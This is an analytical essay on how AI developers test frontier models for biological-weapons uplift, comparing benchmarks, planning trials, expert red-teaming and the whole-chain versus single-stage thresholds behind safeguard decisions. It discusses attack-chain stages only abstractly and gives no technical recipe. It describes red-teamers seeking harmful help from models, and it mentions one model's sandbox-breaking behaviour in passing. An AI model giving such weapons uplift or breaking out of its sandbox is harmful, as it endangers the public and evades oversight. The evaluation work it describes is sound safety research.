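GPT-4 appeared to help experts more than students, but the difference may be due as much to the models they used as to the people. OpenAI's experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version. About 10 percent of student conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with 1 percent for experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, does give a reason to expect a similar pattern, because people with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions than novices and are better at judging the answers.

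In the same year, RAND published an exercise that judged whole attack plans instead of answers about single stages. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) summarise it before reporting a much larger study of their own in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. If the models had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 64 percent of the time. But 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

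Novices with newer models have done much better on written problems. Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to several models and up to 13 hours to work on eight sets of computer-based biology questions. On a set about laboratory work with human pathogens, access to the models roughly quadrupled their performance. Some of this gain may come from novices copying the models' answers. A novice who copies a correct answer scores as well as one who understands it, but may be less able to use it in a laboratory.

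### Questions about failed experiments

Benchmarks put questions directly to the model, with no human participant. Each question in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so even with four statements, random guessing would succeed only about one time in 16. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1 percent.

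OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for SecureBio's virology questions and three other question sets. For the first three sets in the table, the expert mark is roughly the score that only one expert in five would beat. For the last set, it is the share of questions on which the most common expert answer was correct.

| Questions | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
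|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Practical knowledge across all five stages (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra scores below the expert mark on published procedures and above it on unpublished ones, although both sets test whether it can work out why an experiment failed. A developer who relied on only one set could conclude either that the model troubleshoots worse than experts or that it troubleshoots better. The marks are not directly comparable, because each comes from a different and fairly small group of experts. A low score on one benchmark does not establish that a model fails at the stage it tests.

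Models with publicly available weights now also achieve high scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them, including the company's own model, Beam. On the text-only questions in a newer version of the virology test, Beam scored 52 percent and the best model 56.4 percent, while experts scored 21.1 percent. On the pathogen questions used by Zhang and colleagues, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent, compared with an expert reference of 31 percent.

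These scores measure practical knowledge of laboratory work. As Reflection AI cautions, they do not measure whether anyone could carry out the work, or whether a person would do better with the model's help. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, which is sensible but makes it a less direct test of weapons knowledge.

For its Critical level, which concerns experts and novel threats, OpenAI now uses a different type of question, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. There are four such tests, and three of the tests use newly introduced unpublished data. Astra fell short of the provisional mark on all four. OpenAI set these marks using expert opinion and expects to change them as it learns more. The tests are proxies for skill in biological design, so a low score is some evidence that a model can't help with that part of the work, but the tests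 don't cover the later stages.

### One score for five stages

The 60 questions on practical knowledge come closest to a test of the whole chain. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote them to cover all five stages, focusing on places where tacit knowledge or troubleshooting would be a bottleneck. Each question has four possible answers. The set is unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have seen it in training.

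Astra's two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, and the difference is the 16 questions that it refused or did not fully answer. Leaving those out instead of counting them as correct would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, still above the expert mark of 80 percent. But the refused questions might be the harder ones, so these figures don't show exactly how many Astra could have answered.

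Even an accurate total would not show how the model did at each stage. Suppose the 60 questions were divided evenly among the five stages. A model could score 80 percent by answering every question on four stages correctly and every question on the fifth wrongly. Another could get the same score by answering most questions correctly at every stage, with no clear gap. To use the set as evidence about a whole-chain threshold, a developer would need a score for each stage.

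### Plans for acquisition and production

Planning trials test people using a model, not the model alone. In 2025 Anthropic compared people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with and without its models. Gupta and colleagues report that people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier Anthropic trial, in which 30 experts used Claude 3, found no significant uplift. This suggests that newer models help more with planning, but the trials also differed in design.

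The 2025 ratios also come from only eight to ten people per condition, so one person can determine most of the result, and there is no reported test of statistical significance. A ratio also cannot rise as much when people already do well without the model.

Reflection AI's own planning trial is an extreme example. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a known biological threat. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another model with public weights. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, a ratio of more than 16. But 17 of the 20 scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the ratio would fall to about 2.8.

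The company concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The zeros suggest that most people with this little training cannot write a workable plan in five hours with either model. But the trial had no internet-only group, so it did not measure how much either model adds to public tools. The participants also had less training than the novices described in OpenAI's High level, who have a basic relevant technical background. Refusals may explain part of the difference between the groups, since Beam refused 64.6 percent of high-risk biological requests in a separate test and Kimi K3 refused far fewer.

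The scoring system is more informative about the chain than most. An expert marked each plan against 14 requirements, which made up 80 percent of the final score. The other 20 percent depended on how far the plan progressed through its stages in order. Nemesys Insights, the firm that designed the system with outside experts, lets clients change this balance. A plan can earn marks on separate requirements for good work at a late stage even if an earlier one has failed, so this part of the score resembles a single-stage wording. The marks for progress depend on an unbroken sequence, which is closer to a whole-chain wording, but the sequence here covered only production, not the entire attack.

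### A study of complete written plans

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, collected plans from 527 participants across four types of weapon. About 140 worked on biological weapons. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The researchers gave them an agent, a target, a small budget and an aim of at least 100 casualties. The participants then planned acquisition, production, preparation for use and release, and how to protect themselves and avoid the authorities.

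The study compares a model with public tools in two ways. In the first, some participants wrote a plan with a pre-release model, while others used an ordinary search engine. Gupta and colleagues call the difference between the two groups generative uplift. In the second, people who had already written a plan with the search engine revised it with the model on another day. The improvement on their first plan is revisionist uplift. A model might be good at finding mistakes in an existing plan but poor at producing one, or the reverse.

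Experts then rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Technical experts judged the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of each part. Operational experts, who knew about terrorism or organised crime, judged the non-scientific work and the chance that the authorities would intervene. Both groups rated the chance that the whole plan would deliver a weapon and cause the intended casualties.

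The experts rated each part on the assumption that all earlier parts had succeeded, so their ratings are estimates of the conditional probabilities used in the product formula. The same experts also rated complete plans, so researchers could multiply the ratings for the parts and compare the result with the rating for the whole. Large differences would show that the experts were not applying the formula consistently, or that the parts fitted together better or worse than the separate ratings suggested.

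A difference counted as material uplift only if it appeared in both comparisons, was statistically significant after correction for the number of measures, and was at least 10 percent of the measure's range. One such difference, on one measure at one stage, was enough. In this respect the test resembles a single-stage wording, although one of the study's definitions calls for uplift "across key threat chain elements".

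The 10 percent requirement is much harder to meet when the starting probability is small. Suppose experts give plans made with a search engine a 2 percent chance of causing mass casualties. The model would have to raise that to 12 percent, six times as high, to meet the requirement. A tripling to 6 percent would fall well short, although it could count as serious under Google DeepMind's wording about expected harm.

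Gupta and colleagues would count a model as crossing their overall threshold only if it also did well on instruction and reliability. For reliability, they compared the experts' ratings of whole plans with the historical record. Of 89 known biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 (about 26 percent) led to its use. None caused 100 casualties, but four caused at least ten, and the researchers used those four to set a mark of 4 percent for mass casualties. The overall threshold therefore depends on the whole chain as well as on help with a single stage, which is consistent with Amazon's own wording.

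The model did not produce material uplift for biological weapons. It did for radiological weapons, so the procedure could detect an effect. The biological result does not rule out gains smaller than the minimum or gains that appeared in only one of the two comparisons.

The experts disagreed widely about the biological plans that participants had made or revised with the model.

| Average rating of the whole plan | Technical experts | Operational experts | Mark |
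|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the weapon | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Causes mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |

The researchers used the lower rating in each row, which put the model below both marks. If they had used only the operational ratings, it would have scored almost five times the mark for mass casualties. One reason to use the lower rating is that an attack has to work scientifically as well as operationally. But both groups rated the plan as a whole, and the more than sevenfold difference between their ratings shows how uncertain expert judgement becomes once it covers the entire chain. Nobody can check these ratings by carrying out the plans.

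### Where the tests are concentrated

For its bottleneck assessments, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing biological knowledge and autonomous research with benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks. It suggests testing a model's ideas for threats through red-teaming, in which experts try to obtain harmful help from the model. It also suggests trials with people to measure the model's help with troubleshooting, acquisition and release.

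The Forum advises developers to read the results together, because one test is unlikely to show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and several abilities may be more dangerous in combination. It also concedes that the precise combination of evidence needed is unclear. Its list omits magnification, the move from a small quantity to a larger one, so a developer could complete every item without testing that stage.

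Public tests are spread unevenly across the chain.

| Part of the chain | Public tests | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Written tasks and expert red-teaming | Seldom as a separate stage |
| Acquisition | Written plans, questions and computer tasks | Fairly often, but without real purchases |
| Laboratory production and magnification | Troubleshooting benchmarks, written plans and some physical trials | Most often, though seldom for larger quantities |
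| Formulation | Written plans and questions | Seldom, and only in writing |
| Release | Written plans and questions | Seldom, and only in writing |
| All stages joined together | Expert ratings of written plans | Seldom in writing and apparently never in practice |

Even the largest planning study, by Gupta and colleagues, leaves out most of ideation because the researchers chose the agent and target for participants. Studies that use the same name for a stage may also test different work. OpenAI's published example of a 2024 acquisition task includes making the material as well as obtaining equipment, whereas Gupta and colleagues treat production as a separate stage.

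Some of the unevenness is unavoidable. Experts can write and mark troubleshooting questions fairly easily, and answering them is safe. Nobody should test release with a real weapon, so for the last stages developers may only be able to safely collect written answers and expert judgement.

### When failure at a stage counts against the chain

Many of these tests can serve as rule-out tests, in which a developer treats a model's failure as evidence that it has not reached a threshold. If the threshold covers the whole attack chain, it is enough to show that a person using the model would fail at one required stage. Most benchmarks show only that the model scored below a set mark, so the developer still has to show that a person using it would fail at that stage.

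Requiring an expert-level score may be too demanding for this purpose. Astra scored below a strong expert on published procedures, but a novice might do far worse alone and benefit a good deal from its answers. A single attempt can also understate what a persistent user would get. On one of SecureBio's computer tasks, Reflection AI found that Beam averaged 27.9 percent per attempt, but 51.6 percent when only the best of three attempts at each case counted. A user who could recognise the best attempt would get the higher score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also points out that software that lets a model plan and use other programs can make the whole system more capable than the model alone.

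A model that can't help with one stage of an attack could still help someone complete the whole chain if they can get past that stage another way. They may already have the skill, know someone who does, pay for the work, or use another AI model. Suppose 5 percent of potential attackers can complete stage C by themselves. The model's inability to help with C may stop the other 95 percent, but it doesn't hinder this 5 percent, and help with the remaining stages could be what they need.

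A developer who relies on a failure should therefore say who would be unable to continue and why they would have no alternative. The trials provide this evidence mostly for novices. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training, arguing that they could already plan or carry out an attack without AI. This argument is too broad, since a trained biologist may still lack one essential skill that the model could supply.

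### Success at every stage, tested separately

Suppose 100 people take five tests, one for each stage, and 80 pass each test. If the same 20 people fail every time, 80 pass all five. If a different 20 fail each test, nobody does. The same five results are therefore consistent with anywhere from 0 to 80 people passing every test.

Participants in OpenAI's 2024 experiment attempted all five tasks, so researchers could count how many did well on all of them. But each task concerned a different process and agent, so a participant's answers could not form a single plan. The experiment could measure knowledge of the separate stages but not the ability to connect them, which Ouagrham-Gormley calls integration. Prepared exercises leave out most of the work of integration because each starts from a suitable position.

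Beam's results show that a developer cannot infer from a model's high benchmark score that a user will produce a useful plan, even within one part of the chain. Beam scored 61 percent on the pathogen questions, the highest of the 13 models that Reflection AI tested and nearly twice the expert reference. Yet nine of the ten novices who used it to write a production plan scored zero. Their lack of training, the time limit and Beam's refusals may all have contributed, so the trial does not establish the most that Beam could do for someone else.

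The same caution applies when a model produces the plan itself. According to OpenAI, Astra's response was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on a computer task related to acquisition. SecureBio's expert reviewers still had concerns about the response's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would be feasible in practice.

Success at one stage matters more for a single-stage threshold, because the stages do not have to be joined. But a high benchmark score alone does not show that a model has crossed the threshold, because a test of the model without a person or a baseline does not measure uplift. A trial that compares people with and without the model can supply both. To rule out that a model has crossed a single-stage threshold, a developer would need such evidence for every stage, including formulation and release, for which there are few public tests.

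Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for telling new models apart. OpenAI is considering retiring both the 60-question set and the test based on unpublished procedures, because it believes models may be near the highest scores these tests can usefully measure. Once every new model passes a rule-out test, the test can no longer provide evidence that a model is below the threshold, though passing does not establish that a model is above it.

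## How have developers decided when the evidence covers only part of the chain?

Nobody can safely test a complete biological attack, so developers have to use evidence about some of the stages to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI have applied safeguards when they could not show that a model was below the threshold. Both have so far judged their models to be below the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic has named the weaknesses in its models that led to that judgment.

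### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a verdict

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having decided whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It still applied the stricter safeguards tied to that threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for them.

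According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy in force at the time required the company to apply the higher standard of safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests Anthropic used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly, and Anthropic concluded that it did not approach the threshold.

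Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports trials of acquisition planning, virology tasks, questions about weapons knowledge, several tests of biological design and expert red-teaming. None of the tests seems to have focused on formulation or release, though the red-teaming may have touched on them. Anthropic could have ruled out that the model had reached a whole-chain threshold by showing that novices would still fail at one of those stages. It had not shown this, and its own rule required safeguards when the question was unanswered, so the gap in the evidence counted towards treating the model as dangerous. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out."

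Anthropic worded the threshold in two ways in its account of this decision. The main text refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons. A footnote refers to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, so enough help with any one of the three could meet the threshold. The difference did not affect Opus 4, because a developer that cannot rule out that a model meets the main text's more demanding wording cannot rule out that it meets the footnote's either. The difference would matter to a developer trying to show that a model was below the threshold, which would need evidence about all three activities under the footnote's wording but not under the main text's.

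Anthropic aimed its safeguards at long stretches of the chain because experts told the company that most of a model's contribution to the risk would come from helping with slow processes that require repeated conversations. It designed its filters to block extended, end-to-end work on weapons and did not try to block single facts that are already widely available.

Caution was also fairly easy in this case. Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them, expected the filters to require only moderate extra computation, and could still remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

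### What OpenAI infers from a passed test

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks with other software, as High for biology. In its 2026 framework for legal compliance, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

OpenAI also explains in that framework why it so often ends up in this position. Some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached." These tests measure something a model would need to cross the threshold, such as knowledge of laboratory problems. A model without that knowledge is unlikely to get a novice through the work, but a model that has it may still be unable to, because written answers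 are a poor substitute for practical success.

Failing a test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer initially puts the chance that its model has crossed a threshold at 30 percent. It uses a test that 95 percent of models above the threshold would pass, but that 60 percent of models below it would also pass. The chance falls to about 5 percent if the model fails, but rises only to about 40 percent if it passes, so the developer still would not know whether the model has crossed the threshold. Further tests of the same kind will not help much if models pass them all by drawing on the same knowledge.

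OpenAI therefore adds expert red-teaming, consultations and more expensive outside evaluations, and then makes an overall judgement. It also treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. This makes failures less conclusive too, because a model's failure on a test can show that it is below a threshold only if the testers got close to its best performance or left a wide enough margin for what they missed.

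At the Critical level, by contrast, a gap has probably counted against assigning the level. OpenAI treats GPT-Rosalind-6, its October 2026 biology model, as High and not Critical. GPT-6 Astra, which has the same weights, fell short on all four prediction tests that OpenAI uses for Critical. A model that is weak at design would be little use to an expert who needs help with design. The results are less informative about experts who can already do the design themselves, or about the automated route to Critical.

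### Claude Mythos 5: two thresholds, two answers

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports different conclusions for the company's two biological thresholds.

Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but treated the model as if it had. The test results were mixed. The model scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, against a mark of 0.80. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to the model's shorter answers, which skipped small steps that earn points. The model scored 0.56 on SecureBio's virology questions, well above the expert average, but on a biological design test it fell below the lower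 of two levels of concern.

None of the shortfalls changed the outcome. Anthropic would place the model above the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", because of the red-teaming results and because the model was generally stronger than earlier ones for which the company had been unable to rule out the threshold. Under this default, once Anthropic cannot rule out the threshold for one model, a more capable successor is presumed to be above it.

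Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. The evidence covered more of the chain than it had for Opus 4, though no one carried out the steps in practice. Experts probed the model on the whole process of developing a weapon. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, also planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all of their plans had critical gaps when examined closely. In one of two automated tests of biological prediction and design, the model matched top performers among 57 people from the American labour market. Anthropic describes both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, which is similar to OpenAI's point about passing tests.

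The exercise that most strongly suggested the model had crossed the threshold involved defensive work. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could let generalists substitute for world-leading specialists on at least some tasks.

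That conclusion is tentative because there were only six teams. If specialist training made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places about one time in five, so the ranking is quite compatible with the model having cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team used the model, so the exercise could not show that the specialists would have outperformed the non-specialists without it.

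Anthropic named two weaknesses as the "most disqualifying" for this threshold. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It would go along with a user's plan even after identifying flaws in it, and it underestimated how errors build up over a long project.

Each weakness justifies a "no" only if it would stop the kind of team the threshold describes, one that needs the model to replace a scarce specialist. If such specialists are valuable mainly for their original ideas and judgement, a model that lacks both is a poor replacement. But a team with good ideas of its own might need a specialist for something narrower, and Anthropic thinks replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". The company also gave less weight to strong test results because people need scientific and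 technical skill to get the best from a model. That makes sense for ordinary users, but a well-resourced team could hire people with those skills.

Besides these two limitations, Anthropic listed its inability to physically test the model's designs. This is a limit of the evaluation, not a weakness of the model, since the untested designs might work. By including it among the reasons the model fell short, Anthropic came close to treating missing evidence as evidence of inability, whereas for Opus 4 it had treated missing evidence as a reason to apply safeguards.

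The threshold's wording also mattered. Anthropic had introduced the end-to-end wording on 26 May 2026, two weeks before publishing this conclusion. Under the 2025 wording, which went no further than development, Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in June that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it would probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. The timing does not establish that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid finding that the model had crossed the threshold, and the company added safeguards even though it concluded that the model had not.

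According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries, because sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. But Anthropic kept its existing controls against theft. It thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were prioritizing this.

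### Verdicts since June

Anthropic has reached the same two conclusions about several later models. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. In September it concluded the same about Claude Mythos 5.1. It held the judgement on novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards from the previous version.

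*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on chemical and biological (CB) risk, agrees that the model probably had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. The reviewers were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Most of the case depended on experts, possibly fewer than ten, who found the model's ideas, judgement and technical guidance inadequate. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in one design test received two to ten times the resources given to the model. If so, the model's score could understate its ability, which is a particular problem when a developer uses a low score to rule something out. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not asked any outside organisation to check the verdict or make its own preliminary assessment of CB risk.

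Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged the model below the threshold for novel weapons. The blogger thezvi quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card. Teams had 16 hours to complete research tasks with the model, and 13 of the 16 participants in a biological scenario thought this would have been impossible without it. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no submission for any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

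Anthropic again treated the gap in the evidence as a reason to conclude that the threshold had not been crossed. thezvi agrees with that conclusion but objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it. The published figures do not indicate such a score either. The estimate of working days saved fell from 72.5 for Mythos 5 in June to 15 for Mythos 5.2 in November, but the tasks were different, so the fall does not mean that the newer model is less useful.

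### Is "no" easier to prove than "yes"?

A whole-chain threshold seems to favour a verdict of "not crossed", because one missing part is enough to justify that verdict even if there is evidence for most of the others. Developers cannot test the whole chain, so they rely on proxies, and they can always judge a strong result on any one proxy to be suggestive but insufficient. Even a developer acting in good faith could therefore keep concluding that the threshold had not been reached while signs of danger accumulated.

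Some of this imbalance is justified, because a claim about five stages is less likely to be true than a claim about one. Suppose a developer is 80 percent sure, at each of five stages, that the model's help is good enough. If its doubts about the stages are unrelated, it should be only about 33 percent sure about the whole chain, and "probably not crossed" is the right answer. But the doubts may all come from one source, such as uncertainty about whether people could carry out what the model describes in writing. The developer should then be about 80 percent sure about the whole chain. If it treated that one doubt as five, it would answer "no" when its evidence supported "yes". Treating a stage it could not test as one the model had failed would be a similar mistake.

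The decisions on known weapons went the other way.

| Decision | What was missing | How the gap counted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons | A finding that the model was far enough below the threshold | For safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, High | Grounds for ruling the threshold out | For safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5, known weapons | Full confidence that the model had crossed | For safeguards |
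| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Original ideas, strategic judgement and physical tests of the designs | Against crossing |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, novel weapons | Feasible proposals and sound judgement | Against crossing |

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons uses "and", so whole-chain wording does not by itself lead to a finding that a model is below the threshold. The result also depends on what the developer does when it cannot prove either answer. In 2025 Anthropic's rule was to apply safeguards unless a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In June 2026 it placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of the threshold for novel weapons. If Anthropic had applied the 2025 rule to this threshold, it would have had to treat Mythos 5 as needing the next level of safeguards, because a model near the border is not far below it.

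Anthropic's own account is that the evidence is too weak to settle the question in either direction. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biological tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that it is high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If so, the outcome depends on which position the developer takes by default.

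The difficulty of putting safeguards in place may help explain why the default differs between the two thresholds. Anthropic found that it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards by itself at reasonable cost. It warned that the measures it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and that defences against the most capable states do not yet exist. A company can easily act as if a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards are ready. Doing so is much harder when the safeguards may be out of reach, which gives people making a close judgement a reason, perhaps without their noticing it, to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. Nobody can tell from the public record whether this influenced Anthropic. The verdicts may be right, as outside reviewers of the two latest Mythos models believe, and the company accepted a real sacrifice when it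 blocked nearly all biology queries on Fable 5.

Adding safeguards as a precaution also doesn't remove every consequence of an uncertain verdict. In February Anthropic conceded that its uncertainty made a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. And when a developer adds safeguards without finding that a model has crossed a threshold, it can relax them on its own judgement. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before, and the filters may be stopping fewer harmless requests. But Anthropic has not published a level of ability at which the extra blocks must stay, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging the change.

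## Should the trigger be the whole chain, one stage or something between?

When nobody can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the response depends on the developer's judgement. A testable trigger would leave less to judgement, but the easiest triggers to test tend to be the furthest from the final harm. Some companies have therefore added lower levels or early warnings to their frameworks.

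### The case for the whole chain

An attack that stops halfway causes no mass casualties, so a whole-chain threshold reserves the strongest measures for models that bring someone closer to real harm. Google sets its critical levels this way. It identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

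Thresholds based on outcomes may also last longer. Meta argues that the catastrophes it wants to prevent are "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any one model. A threshold that named one laboratory skill could become outdated once automated equipment took over the work, but one that named mass casualties would still apply. However, Google rewrote its outcome wording within a year, and Meta expects to add and remove outcomes as its understanding improves.

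A whole-chain threshold also leaves most biology work unrestricted. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its catalogue of safeguards against biological misuse that the knowledge a model needs to help with vaccines and the study of disease could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. A model that excels at one laboratory skill is useful to many legitimate scientists, and under a whole-chain threshold that skill alone does not trigger restrictions. This advantage ends once a developer treats the threshold as crossed, as when Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5.

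The main objection to a whole-chain threshold is that it may trigger too late. Developers cannot test the whole chain, and they can cite any untested part as a reason to say the threshold has not been reached. A model's help may also make a person who lacks only one skill dangerous long before it enables novices to complete an attack. Defenders of the wording reply that a developer can apply safeguards by default unless the model is clearly below the threshold, as Anthropic did in 2025. They add that it can assess the whole chain for several kinds of people, including those who lack only one stage. The second approach still requires stage-by-stage evidence, because the developer needs to know how much the model helps at each stage a skilled group might lack.

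A whole-chain wording also loses some of its value if developers do not apply it as written. Anterola and colleagues examined version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company "does not appear to take the checkbox wording literally", treating it as a poor proxy for the underlying risk.

### The case for one stage

Single stages are easier to measure. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 55 percent of the internet group completed one core task, but only about 7 percent completed all three. A new trial would need about 200 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent relative improvement on the single task, at the usual level of significance, and about 4,000 per group for the full sequence. Trials also need to be quick, because earlier uplift studies became outdated quickly as models improved, according to the *International AI Safety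 Report 2026*.

Single-stage triggers can also give earlier warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes evaluations in which general-purpose models helped more with some stages of weapons development than with others. A developer watching each stage can act when a model becomes very useful at one of them, without waiting for the rest. Single-stage triggers don't give earlier warning of a model that helps a little at every stage, the case worked out earlier.

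The other reason to watch stages separately is that some people lack only one of them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis from Shanghai AI Lab, pairs capabilities with the people they might help. Experts hypothesised that one capability would considerably help skilled individuals and moderately capable groups, while another would also help novices. If they are right, a test with only one type of user could miss some of the danger.

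A workable single-stage trigger has to specify the person, the stage, the baseline and the size of the improvement. Textbooks and search engines also help with single stages, so they would meet a threshold that counted any help. For example, the trigger might apply if novices with a model complete the specified stage at least 1.5 times as often as novices with the internet but no generative AI. Textbooks and search engines are then part of the baseline and do not count as uplift.

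Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, while Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) considers uplift over currently available tools, including models with public weights. Suppose novices complete stage A 40 percent of the time with the internet alone, 55 percent with a free public model and 60 percent with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by 50 percent relative to Google's baseline but by 9 percent relative to Microsoft's.

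Testing more stages also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a developer that tests five stages has about a 23 percent chance of at least one. With 22 steps, the number in the analysis by Hong and colleagues, the chance is about 68 percent. The developer can set a stricter standard for each test or require the result to appear in two separate comparisons, as Gupta and colleagues did, but either precaution makes the developer more likely to miss a real effect.

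Even a real gain at one stage is little evidence about the other stages. How strong an objection this is to a single-stage trigger depends on what action the trigger requires, because strong evidence about one stage is a good reason to run more tests but a weak reason to halt development.

### Google's tracked level

Here, an intermediate level means a trigger below the main threshold that brings its own required response. Google added one for CBRN risks, which it calls a Tracked Capability Level, in version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. A model reaches this level if it gives uplift in reference scenarios to actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

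Google's critical level differs from its tracked level mainly in requiring harm on a severe scale, so the tracked level lowers the amount of harm required but not the number of stages. A model that greatly helps with one stage of a severe attack does not reach the tracked level if its users are stuck at another stage and cannot carry out a smaller attack either. The tracked level gives earlier warning mainly if models make smaller attacks feasible before larger ones.

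In response, Google promises to develop safeguards, test them, assess the remaining risk, and release the model externally only after an internal governance body judges that risk acceptable. At the critical level it also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards reduce severe risk to an acceptable level. Google recommends a specific level of security for the model's weights only at the critical level, and it may accept a different level of security that it judges adequate.

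Google fixes the process in advance but may choose the safeguards once a model reaches the level. It may also consider other companies' models. If similar public models have few safeguards, Google can judge that its own release adds little risk. The current market can therefore influence how strongly Google responds, even though it uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for deciding whether a model has reached the level.

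When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, it said that it already applied safeguards before models reached critical levels. The tracked level makes part of that practice a rule. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to warn that a model might reach those levels before its next full assessment. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets further analysis and a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. The framework gives no scores for these alerts.

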